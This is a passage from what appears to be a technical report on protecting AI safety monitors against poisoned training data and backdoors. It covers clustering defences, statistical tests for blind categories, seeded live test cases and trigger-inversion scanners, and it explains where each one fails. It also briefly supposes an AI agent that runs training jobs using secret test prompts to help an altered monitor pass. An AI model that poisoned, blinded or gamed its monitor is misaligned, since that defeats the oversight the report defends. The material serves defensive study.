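Monitors pose a further difficulty because the label "harmless" covers subjects as different as recipes and tax questions. Tran and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by merging cats and dogs into one class of pets, and the method still removed nearly all the poison. A developer could also run the method separately on each subject. This would reduce the ordinary variation and, if the poison is concentrated in one subject, raise the poison's share of the data there.

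The method always removes some examples, even from a clean dataset, so for a monitor I would use the scores to choose which examples a person reads before deleting any. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for models that several parties train together, uses a similar score to pick out suspect examples for its next stage.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' method also starts from the trained model's activations, but it looks for a group instead of a direction. It takes the examples with one label, condenses each one's activations to about ten numbers, and sorts the examples into two clusters with the standard k-means algorithm. In their tests, 10% to 33% of a class was poisoned, and the method separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones almost perfectly, including in the film reviews.

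The difficulty is that k-means always produces two clusters, whether or not there is any poison. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to tell:

- **Size.** Poison should form the smaller cluster. But one clean class split 70/30, and one poisoned class split 71/29.
- **Separation.** A measure called the silhouette score is higher when the clusters are well separated. Clean classes scored up to 0.11, while two poisoned ones scored only 0.10 and 0.09.
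- **Retraining.** The developer trains a new model without the suspect cluster and has it classify the examples left out. If a monitor trained this way calls most of a supposedly harmless cluster harmful, the labels are probably wrong. This worked best, at the cost of another training run.

Later studies found cases where the method fails. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean examples don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel. When Tao and colleagues applied the method to image sets containing the natural triggers they had discovered, many entirely clean sets got higher silhouette scores than sets with a trigger. Chen and colleagues report detecting poison only at shares far above the 0.2% in the example of 32 poisoned examples among 16,500. At 0.2%, an algorithm forced to make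 two groups would more likely divide the harmless examples by language or subject than isolate the poisoned ones.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Phantom Transfer* that model judges and word-frequency checks stop standard poisoning attacks. They also produced a poisoned dataset that survived 11 defences, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, though it changed chat models' opinions and did not target a monitor. The researchers recommend combining records of where data came from with checks on the whole dataset and audits of the finished model. A developer can also limit the harm from undetected poison by training several monitors on separate parts of the data and having them vote.

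### Data attribution

Data attribution looks for the training examples responsible for a specific behavior in a trained model. One tool, the influence function, estimates how the model's answer to an input would differ if one example had been left out of the training data.

Data attribution requires a known mistake to trace. Tran and colleagues point out that influence functions don't directly apply to backdoors, since a backdoored model makes no unusual mistakes on typical test inputs. Attribution is therefore most useful after a test or an incident has revealed a miss. A test or incident could realistically reveal a category blind spot, but to find a miss caused by a hidden trigger, the developer first needs an input that contains the trigger.

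The simplest approach is to have a language model read the training data and judge which examples could have taught the behaviour. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda say in *GhostBusters* that this can work well when the behaviour is obvious in the documents, but becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. Their GradDiff method, introduced for such cases, identified the planted trait in a controlled test on Draganov and colleagues' data. A model judge has a better chance of catching a mislabelled harmful request, because the fault is more obvious.

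### Data that arrives after launch

A monitor's training data keeps growing after launch, as users report mistakes and the developer generates examples of new attacks. The developer can keep the new data in quarantine, a separate store that no production training run uses, until it has been through the same relabelling and review as the original dataset.

Reports of false alarms need the closest reading because accepting one means labeling as harmless something that the monitor flags, which is what a poisoner wants. An automatic comparison with the current monitor can't tell an honest correction from a dishonest one, so a person has to judge the content. Reports of missed attacks can also be used for poisoning, even though they add harmful examples. Huang and colleagues planted a trigger this way in *Rapid Poison*.

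Since a few dozen examples may be enough to plant a backdoor, the developer should limit the number of examples any one source can contribute, not just its share of the total. If a model writes a hundred variations on one submitted jailbreak, all hundred should count toward the limit for the account that submitted it.

When training data is generated from a written policy, the same access rules should cover the policy, the instructions for generating examples, and the dataset, because somebody who edits the policy or the instructions can change a whole category of examples without touching the dataset. The developer can also count the dangerous examples for each rule in the policy and look into any rule that has unusually few. The final step of the system that produced Bowers and colleagues' training data removes near-duplicates and always gives the same output for the same input, so a second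 person can rerun it and compare the results.

Before releasing a batch from quarantine, the developer can train two trial monitors, one on the existing data and one on the existing data plus the batch, and compare their decisions one by one. Testing the batch by itself can be misleading because its effect can depend on the data it is combined with. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small digit classifier on data that included 500 mislabelled images with a white patch. The patch caused the planted error on 9.8% of test images of digits that had never carried it in training. When they added 9,000 clean images of the mislabelled digits, the figure rose to 60.5%. Without the clean images, the classifier could learn to associate the wrong label with the digits themselves, but the clean images showed those digits with their correct labels, which left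 the patch as the feature that predicted the wrong one.

Diluting poisoned data with clean data doesn't always have the same effect. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference, but Draganov and colleagues' poison grew weaker as its share of the data fell. A developer can't tell in advance which pattern a new batch will follow, so the trial has to use the full mixture.

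The trial can also test for hidden triggers, because a trigger planted through the batch should appear in its text. The developer can list phrases that are unusually common in the batch, add each one to harmful inputs that the current monitor catches, and check whether the trial monitor misses any of those inputs.

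## Testing a monitor category by category

Checks on the training data cannot catch every blind spot, because an attacker can edit a monitor's weights directly without changing the data. So the developer also has to test the finished monitor. The usual test measures a single miss rate across all harmful inputs, which a blind spot in one category barely changes.

Let p be the share of the harmful test inputs that belong to the blind category, and let m₀ and m₁ be the monitor's miss rates in that category before and after the alteration. The overall miss rate rises by

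p(m₁ − m₀).

Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful prompts, five in each of 200 categories, and the monitor normally misses 5% of the prompts in every category. Somebody then blinds it completely to one category, so its miss rate there rises from 5% to 100%. Because that category's share of the test set, p, is only 0.5%, the overall miss rate rises from 5.0% to about 5.5%. That rise is smaller than the standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at the overall rate would have no reason to investigate.

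Sorting the same 1,000 verdicts by category gives the developer strong evidence of a blind spot. The monitor missed all five prompts in the blind category. If a sound monitor has a 5% chance of missing each prompt, independently of the others, its chance of missing all five is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

But the developer has looked at 200 categories, which gave 200 chances to find something odd. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the probability by the number of comparisons. The result is about 6 in 100,000, still far below the usual cut-off of 5 in 100. Four misses out of five would also be significant after the correction. Three would not, because about one sound monitor in five would have at least one category that bad by chance.

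### How many prompts a category needs

An attacker may settle for a partial blind spot. If a monitor misses half the prompts in a category, a user who tries three different wordings will probably get one through. Five prompts are too few to detect this reliably. The table assumes 200 categories and a normal miss rate of 5%. It shows how many misses would be significant after the correction, and the chance that a partly blind monitor reaches that number.

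| Prompts per category | Misses needed | Chance of detection if it misses half | Chance of detection if it misses a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 2% |
| 20 | 7 | 94% | 21% |
| 50 | 10 | over 99.9% | 84% |

Twenty prompts per category make a test of 4,000 prompts, and fifty make one of 10,000. A language model can easily write that many, so most of the work is having people check that each prompt is harmful and in the right category.

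Even if the monitor catches all n prompts in a category, its true miss rate there may not be zero. The developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, a bound known as the rule of three. If the miss rate is m, the chance of no misses is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. Sixty prompts without a miss therefore put the rate below about 5%, and 300 put it below about 1%, at the same confidence level.

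The approximation works well when n is above 30. For five prompts the exact limit is 45%, so a perfect score rules out little more than total blindness. A sound monitor with a 5% miss rate will usually miss a few prompts out of 60, and three misses put the limit at about 12%.

These calculations treat every prompt as a separate trial, but sixty paraphrases of one request are closer to one trial than to sixty. The same is true of several steps from one agent session. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) shows how much the choice of unit can matter. In one test of a monitor called TS-Guard, each harmful interaction supplied about seven test items on average, and each harmless one fewer than two. The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.90 when every item counted equally and 0.72 when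 every interaction counted equally. That difference is far larger than anything a narrow blind spot would cause. If two test sets are composed differently, a difference in a monitor's overall scores on them may therefore be due to their composition.

### Comparing the monitor with its previous version

No real monitor has the same miss rate in every category. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared several safety classifiers on the same set of answers and found that each was more sensitive to some kinds of harm than to others. For instance, ShieldGemma flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others, but more about chemical and radiological weapons. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), a collection of test items based on organisations' own safety policies, a filter called LLM Guard was tested on education policies and caught 75% of the harmful items in one risk category and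 49% in another.

Miss rates can vary even more between categories. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten freely available safety classifiers on 1,445 prompts. Their combined miss rate was about 8% in the easiest public category and 87% in a group of 28 prompts written for the study. As far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with these classifiers. A developer who expected 5% everywhere would have found dozens of suspicious categories, and the figure of 3 in 10 million would have meant very little.

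The previous version of the monitor provides a better standard of comparison. The developer runs both versions on the same prompts and sets aside every prompt on which they agree. Let b be the number of harmful prompts that the old version caught and the new one misses, and c the number that the old version missed and the new one catches. Retraining always changes some borderline verdicts, but if that is all it has done, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test measures the imbalance:

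χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

For a single comparison, a value above 3.84 would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Young used this test to compare every pair of the ten classifiers. That made 45 comparisons, so the Bonferroni correction lowered the p-value cut-off from 0.05 to 0.0011.

Suppose two categories have 20 prompts each:

| | Old version missed | New version missed | b | c | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
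| A subject that was always difficult | 8 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| A subject to which somebody has blinded the new version | 1 | 13 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Both categories look alarming when compared with a 5% norm. The difficult category no longer does in the paired test, because the new version does about as well on it as the old version did.

With numbers this small, calculating the probability exactly is safer than relying on χ². If each changed verdict is equally likely to go either way, the chance that 12 out of 12 go from caught to missed is 1 in 4,096. That just meets the corrected cut-off for 200 categories, which is 1 in 4,000. The chance for five out of five is 1 in 32, far above the cut-off. To use the paired test on 200 categories, a developer therefore needs each category to include at least 12 prompts that the old version caught.

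McNemar's test is weak on small categories because it uses only the direction of the changes and ignores how rare they are. A developer can measure the usual rate of change by retraining the monitor several times on data already checked and counting how many previously caught prompts each new copy misses. If a new copy usually misses 2% of them, the chance of it missing all five in a category of five is about 3 in a billion. This calculation again assumes that prompts are independent, but a retrained copy may well miss several similar prompts together, so the developer should also check the misses in each category in those trial runs.

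Many monitors also produce a score, which the wrapper turns into a yes or no. Comparing scores can reveal a partial blind spot sooner than comparing yes-or-no answers. If every prompt in one category scores 0.2 lower than before, the way the monitor scores that category has changed, even if most of the scores are still above the threshold.

The comparison detects only what has changed. If somebody planted the blind spot three versions ago, the old and new versions will miss the same prompts, and b and c will both be near zero. The developer should therefore keep an early version and compare each new version with both that one and the previous one. Comparing the verdicts of monitors from different builders can reveal a fault shared by every version of the developer's monitor. Some changes will be intentional, so whoever edits the policy can write down in advance which categories' results should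 change, which leaves a shorter list of unexpected changes.

Somebody should read the missed prompts before treating poor performance in a category as a sign of tampering, because sometimes the labels are wrong. Even well-made monitors evidently disagree about what counts as harmful. *RAG-Safety-Bench* reports an agreement of 0.66 between two respected classifiers, Llama Guard and WildGuard, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

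### Choosing the categories

The written policy is the natural starting point for choosing categories, since each rule describes something the monitor should catch. But most rules are too broad to serve as categories, because results on other prompts can mask a blind spot within a category, just as they can in the whole test. If only two of a category's 20 prompts concern the blind subject, a monitor that always misses that subject will miss about three prompts on average, instead of one. Among 200 categories, several with no blind spot will have that many misses by chance.

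Developers should therefore divide each rule until the categories are about as narrow as the subjects an attacker might choose, such as one class of weapon or one type of fraud. They can also tag every prompt with its language, length and format, then regroup the same verdicts by each tag without writing new prompts. Grouping by length would have exposed the weakness on long prompts that Kramár and colleagues found in their probes. Each regrouping adds comparisons, which makes the threshold for significance stricter, but four misses out of five would still be significant with 1,000 groups instead of 200.

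Names need a separate test because a blind spot could cover one person, company or state that an ordinary test set might not mention. A tester can write 50 harmful requests, or 50 records of an agent's misconduct, each with a blank for a name, and fill the blank with 100 different names in turn. The list should include the names most likely to matter to an attacker: major states and their leaders, large companies, political parties, and the monitor's own developer and its executives. It should also include a few invented names as controls.

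The 50 texts are identical apart from the name, so harder texts can't explain a low catch rate for one name. The low rate may still have an innocent cause. A monitor might reasonably flag a threat against a head of government more often than the same threat against a fictional company, so the fairest comparison is between names of the same kind. The test needs 5,000 verdicts, which cost little to get from an automated monitor. The tester doesn't have to guess the right name in advance, which was the obstacle in Lamerton and Roger's scripted audits.

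An attacker who knows which categories will be tested will choose one that isn't on the list. The tester can make this harder by keeping a long list and drawing from it at random. Suppose the list has 1,000 plausible categories and each release of the monitor is tested on a new random 200. If the monitor has a blind spot in one category, each test has a 20% chance of including that category, and ten tests have an 89% chance of including it at least once.

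Some blind spots will not match any category a tester thinks of. To find these, one person can read all the misses together and look for a feature they share, since a monitor with a 5% miss rate misses only about 50 of 1,000 prompts.

### Who should hold the test

People who train the monitor should not see the test prompts. Even honest trainers tend to fix the failures they can see, and the monitor then improves more on those prompts than on others like them. Copies of public test sets also end up in training data. *GuardNet* (2026), a study of detectors for jailbreaks and similar attacks, reports an extreme case. One widely used detector had an F1 score of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data, but 0.000 on 200 prompts that were new to it.

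Young found the same pattern in less extreme form. The most accurate of the ten classifiers, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the 145 new ones. An IBM classifier fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young acknowledges that the results cannot prove the public prompts had leaked into training. The new prompts were also subtler, and Young wrote them to probe suspected weaknesses, so their difficulty must explain part of the drop. Whatever the cause, a good score on public prompts is poor evidence of how a classifier will perform on private ones.

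Keeping the test prompts secret matters more when the trainer may be the attacker. An insider, or an AI agent that runs training jobs, could use the prompts to make sure that an altered monitor passes the test.

To keep the test secret, a separate team should write and run the prompts and tell the trainers only the monitor's results in each category. Even these results reveal a little about the test each time, so the team should replace some of the prompts after every round. When the monitor fails a category, the trainers should fix the problem with new examples of their own, and the testers should check the fix with unused prompts. Monitors usually log what they process, so the developer must also keep test traffic out of any log that the trainers or their AI agents can read.

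The testers are insiders too, and a single tester could leave out a category on purpose. Having two people write prompts for each category independently reduces this risk. A developer could also bring in outsiders. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside an AI developer and test specific claims about its monitors, such as that they cover every setting in which the company uses its agents internally and that they can be trusted. These evaluators could keep a category test secret from the people whose work it checks.

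### Planting test cases in live service

A test before release covers only the version of the monitor tested, with whatever wrapper the testers used. To check the deployed monitor, a developer can plant harmful test cases, called seeded cases, in live traffic and record which ones it flags. Seeded cases can also show whether a flag reaches a person and what that person does about it.

Airports have used this method on human monitors for many years. Screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a bomb. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. When screeners notice anything suspicious, they press a button, and the machine shows whether it had added a weapon to the image.

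*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The X-ray machines added a weapon to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared each screener's catch rate on these images with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose catch rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images. A score on planted cases is therefore useful for comparing one screener, or one month, with another, but it overstates how many real threats would be caught.

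In the early years, about 100 planted images per screener gave a moderately reliable ranking of screeners. By the last half-year, the same reliability took 189 images, because most screeners were catching over 90% of them and their scores differed little. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when that happens.

An AI developer has good reason to keep test cases that the monitor always catches. The aim is to notice when the monitor suddenly gets worse, and a miss on one of these cases is the clearest sign of that. Harder cases help detect partial blindness, so a good library contains both kinds.

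Airport rules offer a model for running such a system. A regulation of the European Union (2015), which the European Commission (2026) amended as recently as February, requires the following:

- The screener gets no sign that a planted image is coming.
- Only authorised people can reach the controls, and one administrator is responsible for the settings.
- Where the system uses complete images of bags with weapons inside, a screener should not see the same one twice within 12 months.
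- A library used for on-the-job training must hold at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different articles.
- The system keeps each screener's results for at least a year.

The rule against warning signs also applies here. If seeded cases can be distinguished from real ones in the wrapper before the monitor has judged them, somebody can write an exception that makes the monitor look better than it is. Seeded cases should come through ordinary accounts and follow the same route as everything else, and only the testing team should have the list of them.

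Suppose a developer plants one case a day in each of 200 categories. A newly blind category would produce a miss every day. If three misses in a row in any category raise an alarm, a sound monitor with a 5% miss rate will cause a false alarm about once every six weeks, which is tolerable if an alarm leads only to further tests. Waiting for a fourth miss cuts false alarms to about one every two years but delays detection by a day.

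In a service with a million exchanges a day, 200 seeded cases are only 0.02% of traffic, but they add noticeably to the work of human reviewers. At the 0.05% flag rate that Anthropic reported, reviewers would receive 500 flags a day, and the seeded cases would add about 190. The testing team can remove most of the added flags after recording the monitor's verdicts, leaving a few to check that the reviewers are paying attention. The team also has to discard any harmful answer that the main model gives to a seeded prompt, and keep the seeded cases out of the retraining data.

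Airports still run covert tests because planted images check only how well screeners read X-rays, not how well they search bags by hand. AI developers have a similar reason to run occasional rehearsals in which a tester acts like a real attacker from start to finish, without anyone on the monitoring team knowing.

### Limits of category testing

Every test described here relies on artificial examples of harm. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for weapons added to loose items in a tray and 8% for weapons added to bags. A screener can learn to recognise such images, and a monitor may respond to similar oddities in an invented agent session.

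Griffin, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged up to 23% depending on how the testers produced the transcripts (*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, 2026). A developer should therefore produce transcripts the same way for every category and every version. Otherwise, a difference between two categories may come from how the testers wrote the transcripts. Even with a consistent method, the measured rate may be a poor estimate of how much real misconduct the monitor would miss.

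Hidden triggers are a more basic problem, because a backdoored monitor can pass a test on any number of categories, and the rule of three puts no limit on its miss rate when the trigger is present. A tester has no realistic chance of guessing a well-chosen trigger. There are about 7 × 10³⁵ strings of 20 digits and upper- or lowercase letters, and trying a billion every second would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ years. The tests on names might find a few triggers by luck. For the rest, a defender needs methods that search for the trigger using the monitor's scores or internal workings.

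## Searching a trained monitor for hidden triggers

Trigger inversion means working back to a trigger from changes in a model's scores or internal calculations. Other methods look for signs that an input has just set off a trigger, or for inputs on which a model's internal state differs from a clean model's. Researchers have developed most of these methods on image classifiers and chat models, so developers will usually have to adapt them for monitors.

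### Neural Cleanse

The best-known method of trigger inversion is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. Making a sound classifier label every picture as a stop sign normally takes a large change to each picture. If somebody has planted a trigger for that label, a small patch is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for the smallest patch that forces each label:

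1. Pick a label t and a set of ordinary pictures.
2. Define a patch by a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern Δ, which sets what replaces it. A picture x becomes (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.
3. Adjust m and Δ step by step to minimise (the classifier's error when t counts as the right answer) + λ × (the size of m). The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches.
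4. Repeat for every label and compare the sizes.

The comparison uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the typical distance of a size from the median size. Each label gets an anomaly index:

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the scaled MAD comparable to a standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its patch is smaller than the median patch and its anomaly index is above 2.

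Suppose a classifier has ten labels and the patches cover 12, 61, 64, 66, 68, 70, 71, 73, 75 and 78 pixels. The median is 69 and the MAD is 4.5, so the label with the 12-pixel patch has an index of about 8.5. No other label's index is above 1.4.

A monitor usually has only two labels, harmful and harmless, and Neural Cleanse's comparison fails with so few. If the trigger sizes for the two labels are a and b, the median is halfway between them, so each size is |a − b|/2 from it. The MAD is also |a − b|/2, so the index for each label is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. Neural Cleanse could therefore never flag such a monitor, even if a single-character trigger blinded it.

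Some evidence suggests that the number of labels matters in practice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compared several defences on a scale where 0.5 means the defence achieved nothing and 1 means it stopped every attack without reducing accuracy. Neural Cleanse averaged 0.57 on an image collection with ten labels, and between 0.83 and 0.88 on three collections with 43, 100 and 200 labels. The collections also differ in other ways, so the number of labels may not fully explain the difference in scores.

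A monitor has to be compared with other models instead of other labels. The developer can run the same search on the monitor and on a trusted copy (an earlier or separately built version believed to be unaltered) and compare how easily the search flips each one's verdict from "harmful" to "harmless". Even two sound models will differ somewhat, and testing several copies retrained on checked data would show by how much. If the best five-token string found for each clean copy makes it miss between 10% and 25% of harmful prompts, and the best one found for the monitor makes it miss 95%, the gap is unlikely to be chance. It still wouldn't prove that somebody planted the fault, since Tao and colleagues found natural triggers in every clean model they searched.

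### Results from the TrojAI programme

TrojAI, a US intelligence programme described by Reese and colleagues, began in 2020 and tested detectors on a far larger scale than any single laboratory could. The testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, for 27 datasets. The models ranged from networks of a few layers to language models with up to nine billion parameters. Research teams developed their detectors on labelled examples, then submitted them as self-contained software packages. The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the packages, without network access, on models that the teams had never seen.

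The teams settled on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It was fast but worked best on small models with many others to compare them with. Trigger inversion needed much more computing. For models that locate objects in photographs, Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took about 50 hours per model, and the time limit was ten minutes, so one team had to design a faster search. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably the more successful approach, especially as models grew.

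The programme measured success mainly by ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are some of the results for trigger inversion, with one figure for each team that reported one:

| Models scanned | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers (February 2021) | 0.93, 0.90, 0.61 |
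| Classifiers of positive and negative reviews (March 2021) | 0.95, 0.94 |
| Classifiers of positive and negative reviews (April 2021) | 0.94, 0.79 |
| Classifiers of Android apps | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1.00, 1.00 |

The review classifiers are a close match for a text monitor, since they read text and choose between two labels. Inversion is harder for text than for images because a search can change a pixel gradually but not a word. The program PICCOLO represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts them gradually until the added word causes errors. It then checks whether the classifier reacts unusually strongly to any of the most likely words, so it doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. On 3,839 language models, it reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9.

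So having only two labels doesn't rule out trigger inversion, provided there are other models to compare with. TrojAI's teams received 1,656 example models for the March 2021 round, whereas a company with one monitor has only the comparison models it builds itself.

Reusing a detector that someone else tuned is risky. Techniques that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting them took significant work. Even within one field, many detectors were sensitive to details such as the learning rate or the number of training passes. Some detectors worked in new settings without retuning, including one for game-playing agents that scored 0.99 in one environment and 0.98 in another. A developer should therefore test a detector on copies of its own monitor, some with a known test trigger, before relying on a clean result.

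The perfect scores on large language models are less impressive than they look, because the official test had only 12 models and the planted responses were fixed sequences of words. BAIT, the detector that won this round, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the response and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the words that follow. A monitor that answers "safe" or "unsafe" leaves BAIT no continuation to check, because the response ends after one word.

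The testers also tried the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 language models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The detectors' results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors had made little difference, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. An attacker can try again when a trigger fails, so a scanner that finds only reliable triggers will miss others that are still usable. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's largest models because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on ideas or context.

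### Microsoft's scanner

One way to narrow the search is to extract the trigger from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples especially well. The paper's scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's files but not its training data, a trusted copy of the model or knowledge of what the backdoor does. It has four steps.

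The scanner tries to make the model leak its training text by giving it only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and letting it write the rest. With no message to answer, the model tends to produce text like its fine-tuning examples. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks its words.

**Finding recurring strings.** The scanner groups the leaked texts by the short runs of characters they share. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins the overlapping ones into longer strings. It passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

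**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, and puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then adds up three measurements, each of which should be low for a real trigger:

- *Attention* is the weight a language model gives to each earlier token as it processes a new one. When a trigger is present, the tokens of the prompt pay it little attention, as though the model were handling it separately.
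- *Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It falls when a trigger forces a particular response.
- *Divergence* compares the model's behaviour with and without the candidate. The scanner records the response to the prompt alone, then calculates how likely the model is to give that response when the candidate is present. A trigger makes it very unlikely.

For models with a fixed planted response, the scanner weights attention by 0.2, entropy by 0.6 and divergence by 0.2. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

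To test whether the model is backdoored, the scanner adds each of the ten candidate triggers to 24 simple questions with different answers. If a candidate triggers a fixed response, the model's answers all become alike. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate, and classifies the model as backdoored if any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5.

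Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models trained to repeat a hostile sentence when a trigger appeared. It found 36 (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, fragments of the memorised response scored better than the trigger. The scanner also found five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code.

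With only 13 clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21% at the usual 95% confidence level. The 41 backdoored models were also very similar, with the same trigger and the same response. Half of their roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, compared with about 0.1% in Bowers and colleagues' largest training set. A model trained on 1,300 examples of a trigger is far more likely to memorise it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on their own backdoor, trained with a much lower share of triggered examples, and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

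#### Does it suit a one-word verdict?

The tests did not include a safety classifier, and the scanner would need changes to scan one. A monitor that outputs only a number can't leak text. A monitor built from a language model can still generate text, but if training corrected only its verdicts, it may have memorised less of the requests it was trained on.

The final step would fail on a monitor, because it measures how much a trigger changes the similarity among the answers. Suppose a monitor flags 24 harmful prompts, and a trigger makes it pass all 24. It answers "unsafe" every time without the trigger and "safe" every time with it. The similarity among its answers is 1 in both cases, so the change is zero and the scanner reports the monitor as clean. The change is also zero for harmless questions, because the monitor answers "safe" with or without the trigger.

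Entropy has the same weakness, because it doesn't change when a trigger flips a monitor's output from 99% "unsafe" to 99% "safe". Divergence would still work if the developer replaced the ordinary prompts with harmful ones that the monitor catches. Attention might work too, but it would need testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that other measures could replace theirs in the last step. For a monitor, the obvious choice is how much a candidate trigger raises the miss rate.

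### Trying candidates one at a time

The most successful method in *ToxScreen* measures the miss rate directly. This July 2026 study released about 800 backdoored models, based on six general models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each backdoored model has one of four faults: a trigger makes it answer harmful requests, turn negative in tone, turn negative about one person, or classify harmful requests as safe. The last fault makes the study unusually relevant to monitors. The defender in the study has the weights and knows which kind of fault to look for, but has no training data or trusted copy.

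The look-up method inserts each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary into about 150 test prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they cause the fault. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Some of the clearest results came from the six safety classifiers. In three of them, the trigger made the classifier pass between 83% and 100% of harmful prompts, and no token had a comparable effect on the matching clean model.

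Look-up failed on other classifiers. The trigger ranked first on the fragile classifier described earlier, but that ranking was uninformative. On another classifier, 22 other tokens worked better than the trigger. The abstract's claim that look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective is stronger than the results support, since the trigger ranked first in only half the tests.

More importantly, the researchers included the planted trigger in the list of candidates and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment shows that testing the right string in the right place often reveals a classifier's backdoor, but not that a defender would have that string on the list.

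The size of the search depends on the trigger's length. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The table shows the work needed to test every candidate trigger in one position on 150 prompts, at a million verdicts a day.

| Candidates | Number | Verdicts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study's list | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 4 days |
| Every single token | 128,000 | 19 million | 19 days |
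| Every pair of tokens | 16 billion | 2.5 trillion | 6,700 years |

The single-token search needs far fewer verdicts if the developer tests in two stages. In the first stage, the developer tries every token on five harmful prompts that the monitor normally catches with confidence, and keeps the tokens that cause at least three misses. This takes 640,000 verdicts. A trigger that works 83% of the time has a 96% chance of being kept. If an ordinary token causes a miss 5% of the time, about 150 of the 128,000 tokens will be kept by chance. In the second stage, the developer can test the kept tokens on the full set of prompts.

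An exhaustive search can't cover longer triggers, but part of a trigger is sometimes enough to set off the backdoor. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time, though other models needed more of the trigger. A backdoor can also respond to words related to its trigger. In *ToxScreen*, a model whose trigger was a set of phrases for one politician responded just as strongly to the names of other politicians. The test on names described earlier might therefore find such a trigger even if its list leaves out that politician.

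A developer can also test better candidates than random tokens, such as unusual phrases from the training data and the strings that Microsoft's first two steps recover. If one of them turns out to be a trigger, the developer can search the monitor's logs to see who has used it.

#### Why gradient search failed

*ToxScreen* also tested three methods that build a trigger instead of picking one from a list. The basic one starts with a five-token suffix and calculates which replacements would do most to produce the fault. It tries 256 of them, keeps the best, and repeats this up to 300 times. None of the methods recovered a planted trigger. They converged on strings that would jailbreak a model whether or not anybody had tampered with it.

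This result does not necessarily contradict TrojAI's results with PICCOLO, because the two studies defined success differently. TrojAI's detectors only had to tell trojaned models from clean ones, and a partial or approximate trigger can be enough for that. *ToxScreen* counted a search as successful only if it found the planted trigger itself. The gradient searches it describes also aimed at refusals and sentiment, so their failure is weaker evidence about classifiers that give a one-word verdict.

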